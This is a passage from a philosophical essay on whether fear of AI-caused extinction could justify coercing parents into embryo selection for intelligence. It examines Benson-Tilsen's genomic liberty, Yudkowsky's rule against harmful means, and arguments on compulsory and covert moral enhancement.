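The philosopher Julian Savulescu made a stronger claim than Agar about what parents ought to do. In 2001 he proposed procreative beneficence, the principle that parents have a moral reason to select the child who can expect the best life. He thought this justified persuading parents but not forcing them. Thomas Douglas and Katrien Devolder later proposed procreative altruism, which gives parents a moral reason to select the child who will do the most for other people.

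In *Creating Future People*, Anomaly (2024) welcomes the second principle, procreative altruism, because what is best for each child is not always best for everyone. Suppose any child would benefit from the same genetic protection against tuberculosis, but the population would be safer if people's immune systems varied. If all parents did what was best for their own child, everybody could end up worse off. Anomaly asks whether parents would need new laws or norms to coordinate their choices. Selecting embryos in the hope that abler children will prevent extinction is also a form of procreative altruism, because it aims to benefit everyone.

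Robert Sparrow argued, in reply to Savulescu and the philosopher John Harris, that a moral obligation to have the best possible child leads back towards the old eugenics. If parents do wrong by not selecting, and everyone bears the consequences, the state has a reason to pressure them. Savulescu can answer that the state should not enforce every moral obligation. Many people would say, for example, that giving to charity is an obligation the state should not enforce.

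That answer works better when only the child's welfare is at issue. States usually enforce obligations when breaking them leads to other people's deaths, so they punish drunk driving but not most broken promises. A couple who decline selection don't endanger anyone the way a drunk driver does. But someone who thinks that failing to prevent a death is as bad as causing one will see little difference, and will struggle to explain why the couple's obligation should remain a private matter.

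In their 2000 book *From Chance to Choice*, Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler contrasted two models of genetic services. On the public-health model, a government uses the services as it uses vaccination, to improve the health of the whole population. On the personal-choice model, people use them for their own purposes, as they use anything else a clinic offers. The four philosophers found both unsatisfactory because the first can sacrifice individuals for the population's overall health, and the second doesn't adequately address justice or harm to children.

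People who support embryo selection to reduce extinction risk from AI combine the two models. They have the public-health aim of saving lives across the whole population, but they want to achieve it through personal choice. If too few parents choose selection, these supporters must decide whether the aim or personal choice matters more to them.

### Genomic liberty

In *The principle of genomic liberty*, Benson-Tilsen proposes that parents have a right to choose their children's genomes, and that the state must respect it. He does not think every such choice is morally good. He compares the principle to freedom of speech, which protects many opinions that most people find repugnant. He warns that he knows "next to nothing" about law and public policy and expects to change his mind.

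*Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* argues that liberal eugenicists concede too much to the old eugenics because they still look for a general test of which traits are good for a child, such as whether a trait would help with any plan of life. It adds that one can easily imagine a government enforcing that test.

Benson-Tilsen would let a state restrict this right in several cases. It could ban genetic choices that are clearly very unsafe, such as making a man ten feet tall, and choices that remove a core part of human nature, such as conscience. It could stop people from using someone else's DNA without consent, and limit the choices of parents too severely disabled to judge what traits to give a child. It could also forbid choices that would do extreme harm to other citizens, such as making a child very likely to be an extreme psychopath, and choices that would leave a child permanently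 unable to communicate their state of mind.

He also picks out five liberties for special protection. He takes the idea from the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which lists speech, religion and the press separately because legislators are most tempted to interfere with them.

| Liberty | What parents may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-intervention | Leave the child's genes alone, wholly or in any respect | A couple who object to discarding embryos do not select |
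| Propagative | Pass on their own genes and traits | Deaf parents choose to have a deaf child |
| Typicalisation | Move a trait closer to the median | Parents raise a child's expected IQ from 85 to 95 |
| Beneficent | Aim at the child's well-being | Parents choose a longer expected lifespan |
| Altruistic | Aim at a life that helps others | Parents hope for a child who will advance science |

The last liberty covers what Benson-Tilsen hopes some parents will do about AI. But under the first, non-intervention, no law may require parents to use genetic technology, or to change any particular trait if they do use it. This is the only one of the five he calls "very strong". He describes the others as strong or fairly similar in force.

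Benson-Tilsen expects people to fight over the technology. Once it is safe and common, he expects many to think it abhorrent for parents to risk giving a child a terrible disease that they could have prevented. Others will believe that embryos are sacred, and may also feel a religious duty to have children. He wants the two groups to make a bargain in which people who object to the technology tolerate its existence in return for a guarantee that nobody will ever force them to use it. In *New cause area* he estimates, very roughly, that 70 per cent of the public oppose using reprogenetics to increase intelligence, so a great many people would want that guarantee.

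The bargain gives him a reason against coercion that doesn't depend on how much good coercion would do. A government that accepted people's cooperation after promising to leave them alone, and then forced them into clinics, would be betraying them. But nobody has made such a bargain yet. Unless a constitution or at least a law had already set the terms, a later government could say that it never promised anything.

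Benson-Tilsen is unsure about the case of a child who will suffer all her life from a condition that genetic technology could have prevented, and that also keeps her from ever telling anyone. He finds it unthinkable to create such a child. He wants every child to be able to tell the world, if she thinks so, that her parents chose wrongly. But he also thinks that requiring any genetic alteration is extreme and dangerous, and would break the bargain. He writes that he does not know what to think, then suggests that perhaps the state should not intervene even here. He hopes that nearly all parents would freely choose to prevent the condition.

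One of Benson-Tilsen's readers doubted that a society could recognise an exception to a liberty without acting on it, arguing that a use of genetic technology bad enough to lose its protection is bad enough to ban. Benson-Tilsen had said that states might not need to pass any laws under his exceptions, because few parents would make such terrible choices and clinics would refuse to help them. If the reader is right, an exception for the silent child would soon lead to the first law requiring parents to use the technology.

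Benson-Tilsen accepts both procreative beneficence and procreative altruism as moral principles but opposes turning either into law. His main reason against legislating beneficence is that well-being is hard to define and people honestly disagree about what makes a good life. This reason doesn't help much against a mandate meant to prevent extinction, since almost nobody disagrees that extinction would be terrible. To oppose such a mandate, he has to rely on the bargain or on his distrust of the state.

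The principle also has a gap, because it protects parents and so doesn't apply when a state produces children itself. Benson-Tilsen notices this and says that international bodies may restrict states as much as they like, for instance to prevent them from producing "supersoldiers". A state that paid egg donors and surrogate mothers to produce future AI researchers would not violate genomic liberty, and might not coerce anybody. If it forced women to carry the children, it would violate their other rights, and the objection would have to rest on those.

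### How eugenicists came to use force

In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, Benson-Tilsen rejects the view that eugenics was wrong only because it was coercive. If he is right, proponents cannot answer the concern just by favouring a voluntary kind. He writes that eugenicists mostly did not set out to coerce anyone. They wanted to rid the population of disease, spare society the cost of caring for the ill, or bring about a racial utopia, and they found their reasons for wanting these things strong enough to justify abuse.

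He also gives an example of a policy that would be wrong without being coercive. If a government paid only light-skinned people to have children, nobody would have to accept the money, but the policy would still treat some people's children as more desirable than others'. A subsidy only for children with high predicted intelligence would raise a similar worry, though it need not be racist.

He thinks the central belief of eugenics is that some traits are good and others bad, that these traits affect everyone, and that "we" should therefore make sure children have the good ones. He himself hopes children will be healthy, intelligent, wise and kind, but he objects to deciding that other people's children should have a trait because one believes it is good. To show why, he imagines a movement that wants everyone to say good things and not bad things. Almost anyone would agree with the aim, but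 a government that took responsibility for achieving it would need a ministry to control speech.

Benson-Tilsen explains how large benefits make coercion tempting. Once people think of reproduction as serving a collective, they weigh one person's freedom against a benefit to everybody in it, and the benefit nearly always seems larger. He says the collective might be a nation, a race, or even all of humanity, including people not yet born. He adds that people who think the future of the world depends on who has children may feel an urgency that overrides their liberal principles.

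That accurately describes the danger in his own argument about AI. Premise 1 sets a couple's freedom against the lives of everyone now alive and perhaps $10^{16}$ people in the future, and short AI timelines make the matter urgent. A proponent can't reply that the old eugenicists were wrong about genetics while she is right, because the better science that would make her predictions more accurate would also make coercion more effective.

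His remedy is to change the reason for developing the technology. He says it is justified because it gives parents, acting for their future children, more control over those children's genomes. He also says that "almost regardless" of how much good some genes would do society, the benefit does not justify forcing anyone to have them. If people could affect genes only by grievously interfering with reproduction, he adds, they would have to find another way.

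### The motivational firewall

Benson-Tilsen still works on reprogenetics mainly to reduce the risk from AI, so he needs to keep that motive out of policy. He calls this separation a motivational firewall. In *New cause area*, he distinguishes his motive from what he does and from the reasons he offers society for developing the technology. Those reasons are that parents could have healthier and more capable children, and he wants them to be sufficient for someone who thinks AI poses no danger at all. The firewall is meant to stop anyone from using a supposed benefit to humanity to pressure people about having children.

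He states his motive openly and thinks honesty requires him to. The firewall is a commitment about which reasons may count in a public decision. Similarly, a nurse might tell everyone that she took her job to support her family and still agree that her need for money is no reason for a patient to accept treatment.

The firewall would block the reductio if governments kept to it. The case for encouraging embryo selection would no longer use premise 1, and parents' freedom can't justify overriding that same freedom. Children's health is a less safe reason, because governments sometimes override parents to protect a child's health. So the public case has to rest first on parental choice, with the health benefits explaining why parents might value that choice.

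Benson-Tilsen himself would oppose a mandate because of the value he places on freedom, not because of the firewall. He thinks reducing existential risk should be the top priority among causes, which would give him a reason to favour a mandate if he became convinced that it would reduce the risk much more than a subsidy. But he says elsewhere in the discussion that he isn't trying to be a straightforward consequentialist, and his writing on genomic liberty makes clear that he values people's freedom for its own sake. The firewall is meant to stop other people, who might share his fear of AI without sharing his view of freedom.

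Many such people are close to his project. Undark (2026) reported on a meeting that the Berkeley Genomics Project held to bring together investors, companies, scientists and parents. It took place at Lighthaven, a converted hotel that serves as a base for the rationalists, an online and local community with a strong interest in the dangers of AI. The fundraising appeal *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* mentions reducing disease, then calls reprogenetics one of the top few priorities for decreasing existential risk from AI.

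The appeal respects the firewall, since it asks donors for money and puts no pressure on parents. But it means that some donors may fund the technology because of AI. If parents then show little interest in intelligence, those donors will be disappointed and may look for ways to change parents' minds. A sympathetic commenter on *New cause area* treated the separation partly as good marketing, writing that the public doesn't take AI risk very seriously, so talk of healthy and happy children would probably be more persuasive. Someone who sees the firewall that way has no reason to keep it once the public becomes frightened of AI.

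Benson-Tilsen suggests that effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good, could adopt the same separation. He says it might work differently, or not at all, in a large social movement, and that he hasn't thought about this.

Suppose a health minister reads Benson-Tilsen's work and is persuaded that AI could cause human extinction. She introduces a subsidy for embryo selection, but only 28 per cent of couples use it. She has never promised to keep her fear of extinction out of her decisions, and may think it her duty as a minister to act on it. Benson-Tilsen's decision to keep his own motive separate gives her no reason to do the same. To persuade her not to impose a mandate, he would need to show that a mandate is wrong even if she is right about AI. If he can show that, he can rule out coercion without the firewall.

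Institutions can sometimes keep a motive out of law. In 1987 the US Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law on the teaching of creationism because it found that the legislators' purpose was religious, although they claimed to be protecting academic freedom. A court could similarly strike down a reproductive law whose purpose was to give the population certain genes. A rule against such laws would have to exist before the minister took office, and judges would have to be willing to enforce it while other officials warned them that everyone might die.

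Benson-Tilsen proposes some weaker protections that would take effect sooner. Clinics would keep parents' choices private, so that neighbours and officials could not easily pressure them. Many companies would provide the technology, so that no single owner could control it. Governments could subsidise it only neutrally, for example by giving vouchers to all parents rather than only to those who have non-autistic children.

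Neutral subsidies would serve the AI goal less well than subsidies that favour intelligence, because couples who choose embryos for other reasons have fewer exceptionally intelligent children. A person who cares mainly about AI risk will therefore want the subsidy to favour intelligence. If proponents keep to neutral subsidies anyway, that is some evidence that they take the firewall seriously.

### Whether extinction is a good enough reason

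Benson-Tilsen leaves room for exceptions to his principle. He writes in *The principle of genomic liberty* that a state would need "very good reason" to encroach on the specially protected liberties, and in his essay on eugenics that people should not pool their reproductive aims into collective goals "unless absolutely necessary". Preventing the death of everyone on Earth seems to be a very good reason, if anything is.

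However, the importance of an aim doesn't show that a particular policy would achieve it. A government that expects a mandate to lower the risk by only 1 in 22 million, as in the illustrative example, has a very good reason to prevent extinction but little reason to think that forcing couples will do it. Under the First Amendment, American courts generally ask whether a law that restricts the content of speech serves a compelling interest and whether a less restrictive law could protect that interest. If a very good reason for coercion has to pass both tests, a mandate fails as long as the state can still find volunteers or pay egg donors.

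"Absolutely necessary" is harder to satisfy. Benson-Tilsen would make a pause on AGI the first priority, so he can hardly say that a mandate is necessary now. In his terms, it could become necessary if governments failed to agree on a pause, researchers gave up on alignment, and a powerful new method worked but hardly anyone wanted it. He has said that people should look for another way if the only way to affect genes is to interfere grievously with reproduction, but he has not said what they should do if they can't find one.

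His exception for extreme harm to other citizens raises the same problem. If $10^{16}$ future lives are at stake, one couple's refusal to use selection reduces the expected number of future lives by about 300. Even an extremely violent psychopath is unlikely to kill that many people, so an ordinary couple who conceive naturally would do more expected harm than the child he would let the state forbid. He can answer that the harm must be clear and probable as well as large, and that the couple will almost certainly harm nobody. That requirement would rule out a mandate based on tiny chances of extinction. But like the threshold deontologist's requirement that force be likely to work, it would protect less against a mandate for much stronger methods.

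He was tempted to let the state override its most important guarantee because one child might suffer without being able to say so. It is hard to believe he would be less tempted if billions of people were going to die. But he leaned towards keeping the guarantee even in that child's case, because he thought that breaking it once would betray the people who had relied on it, and he might keep it in the face of extinction for the same reason.

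How officials would apply Benson-Tilsen's words matters more than what he would do himself. They would decide what counts as a very good reason, probably while frightened. The history of free speech is discouraging. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had distributed leaflets against the wartime draft. The First Amendment had not changed, but the judges thought war justified restrictions they might have rejected in peacetime. Later courts protected speech much more strongly, but by then people had already gone to prison.

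Benson-Tilsen's principle resembles threshold deontology, but he doesn't state a threshold. He could make it stricter by removing the word "almost" from his statement about benefits to society, so that no benefit to humanity, including preventing extinction, would ever justify forcing parents to use genetic technology. Officials would then have less room to interpret the principle, but he would face the same problem as absolutists in the case of the woman whose blood test would prevent extinction.

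He could defend a strict rule without believing it gives the right answer in every imaginable case. Governments that claim to face an emergency are often mistaken, and every government that fears extinction will think it qualifies for an extinction exception. A rule with no exception would give the wrong answer in the blood-test case, but that case will probably never happen, and the rule would give the right answer in many cases that might happen. But this argument rests on comparing the results of the two rules, so it depends on how often governments would misuse the exception and how much they would lose by not having it.

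### Who would control the technology

A critic responding to *New cause area* accepted that Benson-Tilsen wants to avoid coercion and racism, but thought his intentions hardly mattered. The critic told him, "You aren't in charge of society," and argued that once the technology exists, voters in democracies and a few bad people in dictatorships will decide how to use it. The critic added that people who regard another group as genetically inferior have usually gone on to mistreat it. For example, if Bulgarians enhanced their children and Romanians banned the practice, Bulgarians might come to look down on Romanians and mistreat them.

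Benson-Tilsen replied to the second point that children whose parents used the technology would vary widely and overlap with everyone else, so no clear line would separate two groups. Cheap and widely available technology would also make it less likely that a small class would keep the benefits to itself. These replies are plausible for modest improvements within one country. They are less convincing if the methods added 50 IQ points, or if one country used such methods for decades and its neighbour did not.

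On the first point, he agreed that a list of permitted and forbidden uses would not be enough. He wants a society to work out its attitude to reprogenetics before the powerful methods arrive, and a diverse liberal democracy, preferably the United States, to develop them first. Other countries would then have a successful liberal example to copy. This could help, since countries copy each other's medical practices. But an example cannot bind a government that wants something else, and the United States has itself sterilised people by force.

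Another commenter feared that dictatorships would impose useful traits on their people to become more competitive, and that democracies would then have to require enhancements to keep up. Benson-Tilsen answered that dictatorships could already force people to use IVF and genetic testing, and as far as he knew they didn't. Controlling how a whole population reproduces would take enormous violence. He admitted that the temptation would grow as the technology improved. Present selection adds a few IQ points at most, so the fact that no dictator has required it is weak evidence of what one would do with a method that added 50.

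He would like international rules, for example that no regime should ever coerce its subjects to have children, or coerce them to have certain personality traits. He said that such rules might be hard to state precisely. Neither rule would clearly forbid the mandate in the illustrative example, which applies only to couples who want children and concerns the children's intelligence. An international version of his right not to intervene would forbid it, but countries would have to agree to one and somebody would have to be able to enforce it.

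Benson-Tilsen has more confidence in professional norms. Doctors and scientists have some power over a government because it can't use the technology without them. IVF requires specialists in medication, ultrasound, anaesthesia and surgery, and researchers have to collect new genetic data before polygenic scores work well for people of different ancestries. Scientists could also refuse to do some of the research. He would oppose any work on a score for obedience, though he notes that scores for harmless traits might also predict obedience a little.

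Refusal by professionals would be most effective while the technology was difficult and expensive. Benson-Tilsen wants it to become cheap, simple and widely available so that the rich don't keep it to themselves, and he wants the science to be open so that no single company controls it. Both changes would make it easier for a government to do without the doctors who refused. Keeping the methods difficult or secret would preserve the professionals' power but concentrate it in a few clinics, which he regards as another danger.

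One reader of *The principle of genomic liberty* thought that even voluntary use could make AI more dangerous. If rich countries gave their children advantages that poor countries could not afford, the resentment might prevent the international cooperation that AI requires. Benson-Tilsen took the worry seriously and wondered whether he should campaign against export restrictions on the technology. The exchange also shows how hard it is to keep AI out of the discussion, since the reader shared Benson-Tilsen's concern about AI and used it as a reason to be suspicious of genetic freedom, just as the health minister might use it as a reason for a mandate.

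Benson-Tilsen's last reply was moral. He found it strange to give up a technology that could help his own child because somebody else might use it to harm theirs, and he did not want humanity to progress only as fast as its least moral country. Many people would agree, since we don't blame the inventors of vaccines for every government that has abused medicine. But they might judge an inventor differently if he knew that his main reason for working on a technology was also the one a government would be most likely to give for forcing people to use it.

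## Refusing or accepting coercion on consequentialist grounds

Benson-Tilsen can oppose a mandate because he values people's freedom for its own sake. A strict consequentialist, who judges policies only by their results, doesn't have that reason and seems bound to support a mandate if he believes it would do far more good than harm. Some consequentialists still refuse, because they distrust the kind of thinking that leads to such beliefs. Others have argued that the danger of catastrophe justifies compulsion.

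### Yudkowsky's rule against harmful means

Yudkowsky, who also wants to delay AGI and amplify human intelligence, set out the case for refusing coercion in his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He thinks evolution gave people a tendency to seek power while sincerely believing they are serving others. A revolutionary begins by feeling morally superior to the corrupt rulers he wants to replace. Once he has power, he becomes corrupt too, without having planned to, because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. Yudkowsky calls a mind with this flaw "corrupted hardware".

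If a person who wants power concludes that everyone would benefit from his seizing it, his conclusion is poor evidence, since he would probably have reached it even if it were false. Yudkowsky therefore recommends a rule that, for the good of the group, people should not murder or cheat their way to power, even when doing so would benefit the group. The rule sounds contradictory, but he says "would benefit" rather than "seems to benefit" because a man who wants power will insist that in his case the benefit is real.

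Yudkowsky opposes letting ends justify means because he finds that humans who reason this way do terrible things, not because he thinks harmful means are wrong in themselves. He wouldn't apply the same rule to a society of AIs that made accurate estimates and had no tendency to become corrupt. He thinks a well-designed AI might rightly push one person in front of a train to save five if its only other option were letting the five die. The rule therefore doesn't protect people from coercion that a trustworthy AI recommends. This hardly matters here, because a government with such an AI would already have solved the problem that the selected children are supposed to solve.

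The rule also depends on which mistakes people tend to make. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who overestimate how much their actions hurt others. They would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. By the same reasoning, if governments were usually too slow to use force, as some are in epidemics, they should use it more readily. Yudkowsky says history supports his view of people, but gives no figures.

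### Breaking the rule when it pays

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to keep a rule when breaking it would do more good. Consequentialists are supposed to care about results, so it seems they should break Yudkowsky's rule whenever that would be better.

The reply is that nobody can follow that advice, because a health minister can only break the rule when breaking it seems better to her, and the rule exists because such judgements are unreliable. A commenter under the essay noted that the philosopher R. M. Hare had made a similar point. Hare thought that an archangel with perfect information and no bias could judge each act by its results, but that human beings usually do better by keeping to firm principles.

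This works only if the judgements are very unreliable. Suppose ministers in a hundred countries each become convinced that a mandate would lower extinction risk by 45 in a billion more than a subsidy, as in the illustrative example. Sixty are right, but the other forty's mandates would raise the risk by the same amount. On average, a mandate then lowers the risk by 9 in a billion, which is worth 90 million lives if $10^{16}$ are at stake. A rule against mandates would forgo that benefit. For the rule to do better at such stakes, at least half of the ministers must be wrong. If more than half are wrong, a larger future makes the rule more valuable, because their mistakes put more lives at risk.

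The minister could also ask other people to check her reasoning. Yudkowsky worries about a person who trusts her own sense of righteousness, but a parliament, a court and a panel of hostile scientists don't all gain from the same mistake. He accepts that institutions sometimes have to harm innocent people, and notes that every legal system involves a choice about how many innocent people to jail in order to catch the guilty. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that countries should ban large AI training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

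That is consistent with his essay, which forbids murder and cheating one's way to power, but not the enforcement of law. So a law that fines couples for declining embryo selection, passed openly after a long debate, doesn't clearly break his rule either. Yudkowsky could point out that the owners of the data centre would be endangering everyone, while a couple who decline selection endanger nobody. But that argument concerns what people may do to the innocent, not corrupted hardware. To extend the rule to reproduction, a proponent would have to show that governments make self-serving mistakes about it especially often.

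### Balwit's and MacAskill's limits

Avital Balwit, replying to Torres, doubts that someone who had understood longtermism and thought carefully about it could conclude that she ought to do something harmful. One reason is that many longtermists give to charity or avoid meat, and spend their careers trying to prevent wars and pandemics. This is weak reassurance if Yudkowsky is right, because the revolutionaries he describes also start out as idealists. Balwit adds, correctly, that longtermism doesn't recommend acts that would damage the long-term future, but the reductio concerns coercion that would improve it.

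Her best answer is that someone who isn't sure which moral theory is true should be wary of extreme acts that only one theory supports. How much this helps depends on how she combines the theories. If she gives each theory votes in proportion to her confidence in it, and she is 90 per cent confident that forcing women into clinics is wrong whatever the benefit, the mandate loses. If she instead multiplies the mandate's value under each theory by her confidence in that theory, 450 million expected lives still count as 45 million at 10 per cent confidence in pure consequentialism, which may be enough to favour the mandate.

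MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it leads to the best outcome. A strict consequentialist can accept only the first claim. That claim resembles Yudkowsky's rule, but "almost never" allows exceptions, and a minister who thinks eight billion lives are at stake will wonder whether coercion is one of them.

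Knowing such a rule may not be enough to make people follow it. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had promised to give his fortune to effective altruist causes. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding its customers. He had moved among people who knew the arguments against what he did. After the collapse, effective altruists condemned fraud in the service of good causes, and some linked to Yudkowsky's essay, which was by then 14 years old. Nobody can be sure how far altruism motivated Bankman-Fried, and one man's crimes are weak evidence about a whole movement.

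### Whether self-distrust also counts against encouragement

Yudkowsky warns about people who do something for an unselfish reason and end up serving themselves. Advocates of embryo selection fit that description quite well. Some own companies that sell it. People praised since childhood for being clever also have an interest in believing that cleverness is what the world needs most. If such motives are a reason to distrust a minister's case for mandating embryo selection, they are also a reason to distrust the case for subsidizing it.

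A proponent can reply that mistakes do less damage when people are free to refuse. They should be smaller, because fewer couples take part, and more dispersed, because parents want different things. They should also be easier to reverse, because couples can stop as soon as they hear of a problem, whereas a government would have to admit that it forced people into a mistake.

Most of this is right, though each advantage has limits. If 60 per cent of couples in the illustrative country accept a subsidy, a hidden flaw in the polygenic score affects about 2.2 million children a year, compared with 3.6 million under a mandate, a reduction of less than half. Choices are also less dispersed than they look if competing companies build their scores from the same few genetic databases. Although couples can stop using a bad score, nobody can reverse its effects on children already born.

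Parents' freedom to refuse is still a valuable check, because they don't share the advocates' interests. A couple will be reluctant to pay for a test that harms their child, even if the company's founder strongly believes in it. But parents can't tell whether a generation of abler children would make AI safer or bring AGI closer, and if their own child benefits, they have little reason to ask. If greater intelligence turned out to hasten extinction, the mistake would be large and irreversible, even if every couple had chosen freely.

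An advocate's distrust of his own judgment is a much stronger reason against forcing parents than against helping them, at least when the concern is harm to families. It gives him less reason to prefer encouragement to coercion when the concern is that abler people might be dangerous. An advocate who takes this distrust seriously should put little weight on his own claim to be saving the world and more on benefits that parents can judge for themselves.

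### Persson and Savulescu's case for obligatory moral enhancement

The best-known argument in bioethics that the risk of catastrophe justifies compulsion is about making people more moral. Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson published it in 2008, and Harris quotes its main claims in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). Persson and Savulescu argue that it is much easier to do great harm than an equal amount of good. Scientific progress lets ever smaller groups kill millions, for instance with biological weapons, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress. They argue that among billions of people, a few are bound to want to use such weapons unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement.

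Persson and Savulescu conclude that if anyone develops safe moral enhancements, there are strong reasons to think their use should be "obligatory". They use "moral enhancement" to mean biological treatments that improve people's moral dispositions. They admit that nothing powerful enough exists or is likely to exist soon. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they add that traditional moral education will probably not be enough.

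They also mention mass genetic screening and selection as a way to deal with the dangerous few, but say in the same sentence that there is no morally acceptable way to do it effectively enough. So although the two philosophers were willing to consider compulsory treatment for all of humanity, they thought mass genetic selection unacceptable, at least in any form that would work.

Compulsion is much easier to defend for moral enhancement than for embryo selection. If one person in a billion would destroy the world given the chance, there are about eight such people. Moral enhancement could reach 99 per cent of humanity and still fail to prevent this, because all eight might be among those who refused. Embryo selection is meant to produce some people who are exceptionally good at solving problems, and a couple who decline don't stop other couples' children from solving them.

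Even moral enhancement would not always need to reach everyone. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* notes that some of the dangers, including climate change and antibiotic resistance, come largely from people's unwillingness to change their behaviour. A voluntary programme that made half of humanity less apathetic could greatly reduce those dangers.

Persson and Savulescu think that raising intelligence before improving morality increases the danger, so anyone who accepts their premises should also hesitate to encourage selection for intelligence. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, read the argument as giving at least one good reason to consider opposing further cognitive enhancement, but they object that delaying cognitive enhancement could also delay moral enhancement. But if Persson and Savulescu's argument does support coercion in reproduction, it may support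 a ban on selecting for intelligence more readily than a mandate.

Savulescu and Persson later imagined a computer they call the God Machine, which would predict people's decisions and prevent the morally atrocious ones. Sparrow objected in *Better living through chemistry* that people can be unfree even if the machine never stops them, because someone else has power over what they can do. He also thought people were much more likely to use such technology for ill than for good. Persson and Savulescu replied to Harris in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), where they argue that the machine would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the limits it imposes.

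### Crutchfield's case for secrecy

The philosopher Parker Crutchfield goes further than Persson and Savulescu. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, he argues that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, people should receive it without knowing. He assumes that moral enhancement is safe, effective and necessary to prevent what Persson and Savulescu call ultimate harm, meaning the end of humanity or conditions so bad that life is not worth living. Doctors might give it to children along with their vaccines and leave it out of their medical records, or officials might add it to the water supply.

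He treats this as a public health matter, where people already accept quarantine and compulsory vaccination, and compares a secret programme with an open one. He argues that fewer people would escape a secret programme, so it would be more likely to prevent the catastrophe. The state would not have to fine or imprison anyone for refusing, and rich people could not buy their way out. He also argues that people would more easily accept their improved characters as their own if they didn't know the source of the change. He concedes that an open programme would be more transparent and might do more for trust and solidarity, but he thinks these values matter less than liberty, equality and the prevention of disaster.

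Crutchfield's treatment of liberty is hard to accept. A fertility clinic could secretly score a couple's embryos, implant the one with the highest predicted IQ, and tell the parents that it chose the healthiest-looking one. No official threatens the couple, and they never feel frustrated, so on Crutchfield's reasoning the clinic has restricted their liberty less than a law requiring them to choose that embryo would. But most couples who later found out would say that the clinic had already taken the decision from them when it lied.

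In *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, Alexander Zambrano questions whether moral enhancement is a public health matter and argues that Crutchfield overlooks two reasons why an open programme would better respect people's autonomy. Crutchfield defended both parts of his argument in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019).

Crutchfield points out that readers can also reverse his argument. If secret enhancement is unacceptable, and compulsory enhancement would have to be secret, then enhancement should not be compulsory. The reductio against embryo selection has the same form. In the article, Crutchfield leaves the choice to readers, but in *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021) he argues that everyone should receive moral enhancement without knowing it.

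### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom begins his argument about surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen from common materials, some people would, and cities could not survive.

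The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have such varied motives that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a halving of world economic output for more than ten years.

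To show what would be necessary against the worst kind of black ball, Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Computers analyse the recordings, and officers step in when somebody appears to be building a weapon. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be sure it is false, and he doesn't recommend introducing the devices now. If the hypothesis is true, it gives a reason for much stronger policing and global government, but he says other considerations might outweigh that reason, including the danger that such powers would lead to tyranny.

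If anyone could build a dangerous AGI on an ordinary computer, Bostrom's vulnerable world argument would support monitoring what people do with their computers. It would not support controlling how they have children, because a couple who conceive naturally are not developing a dangerous technology. Proponents of embryo selection might hope that more capable people would find a safeguard less oppressive than universal surveillance. That hope gives them a reason to want such children, but it is not evidence that forcing parents to select embryos would produce a solution in time.

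### Harris and Rakić on freedom and survival

Harris defends freedom with a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that people who can't do wrong don't choose to do right, so there is no virtue in what they do. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), he returns to the question of whether something could count as a moral enhancement if it stopped people from choosing to try to be good.

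This objection doesn't apply in the same way to embryo selection. A child with a slightly higher IQ is as free as any other child to behave badly. A mandate would take away the parents' freedom to decline, but they could still behave well or badly in the rest of their lives. To oppose the mandate, Harris has to rely on his more general view that freedom is at least as precious as life. He says he would not wish to give up freedom for survival, though he admits he might lack the courage when the time came.

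A person may choose to die rather than give up freedom, but a government that lets eight billion people die on that principle makes the choice for all of them, and many would accept a fine to survive. Crutchfield points out that the dead have no liberties, so someone who cares about freedom also has a reason to prevent extinction. Harris's view is more persuasive if survival requires permanent slavery than if it requires a $5,000 tax.

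Harris also disputes the facts. Persson and Savulescu illustrated how easy it is to do harm by citing a gunman who killed 32 people within minutes at Virginia Tech. Harris answers with a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009 and probably saved all of the roughly 290 people on board. This example is weaker than it looks, since the passenger could save so many people only because somebody else was about to kill them. His example of vaccination is better, since the eradication of smallpox has protected huge numbers of people from a disease that nobody was spreading on purpose.

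Harris thinks improving people's cognitive abilities is humanity's best prospect of self-defence, a conclusion that advocates of embryo selection will like. Catastrophe could come from incompetence, a new disease or an asteroid as well as from malice, and moral enhancement would do little about the first three. He also thinks people would die while we waited for moral enhancement. He may be too optimistic about how people would use their new abilities, but his case for cognitive enhancement leaves people free.

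The philosopher Vojin Rakić thinks that people who argue for compulsion value survival too highly, a mistake he named in the title of his 2014 article, *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias*. In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) agree that preventing existential risks may seem to require much stronger surveillance and global coordination, both of which reduce freedom. But they regard freedom as essential to being human, so they think losing it would itself do some existential harm. To avoid both extinction and totalitarianism, they propose voluntary moral enhancement that encourages people to think long-term and respect each other's liberty.

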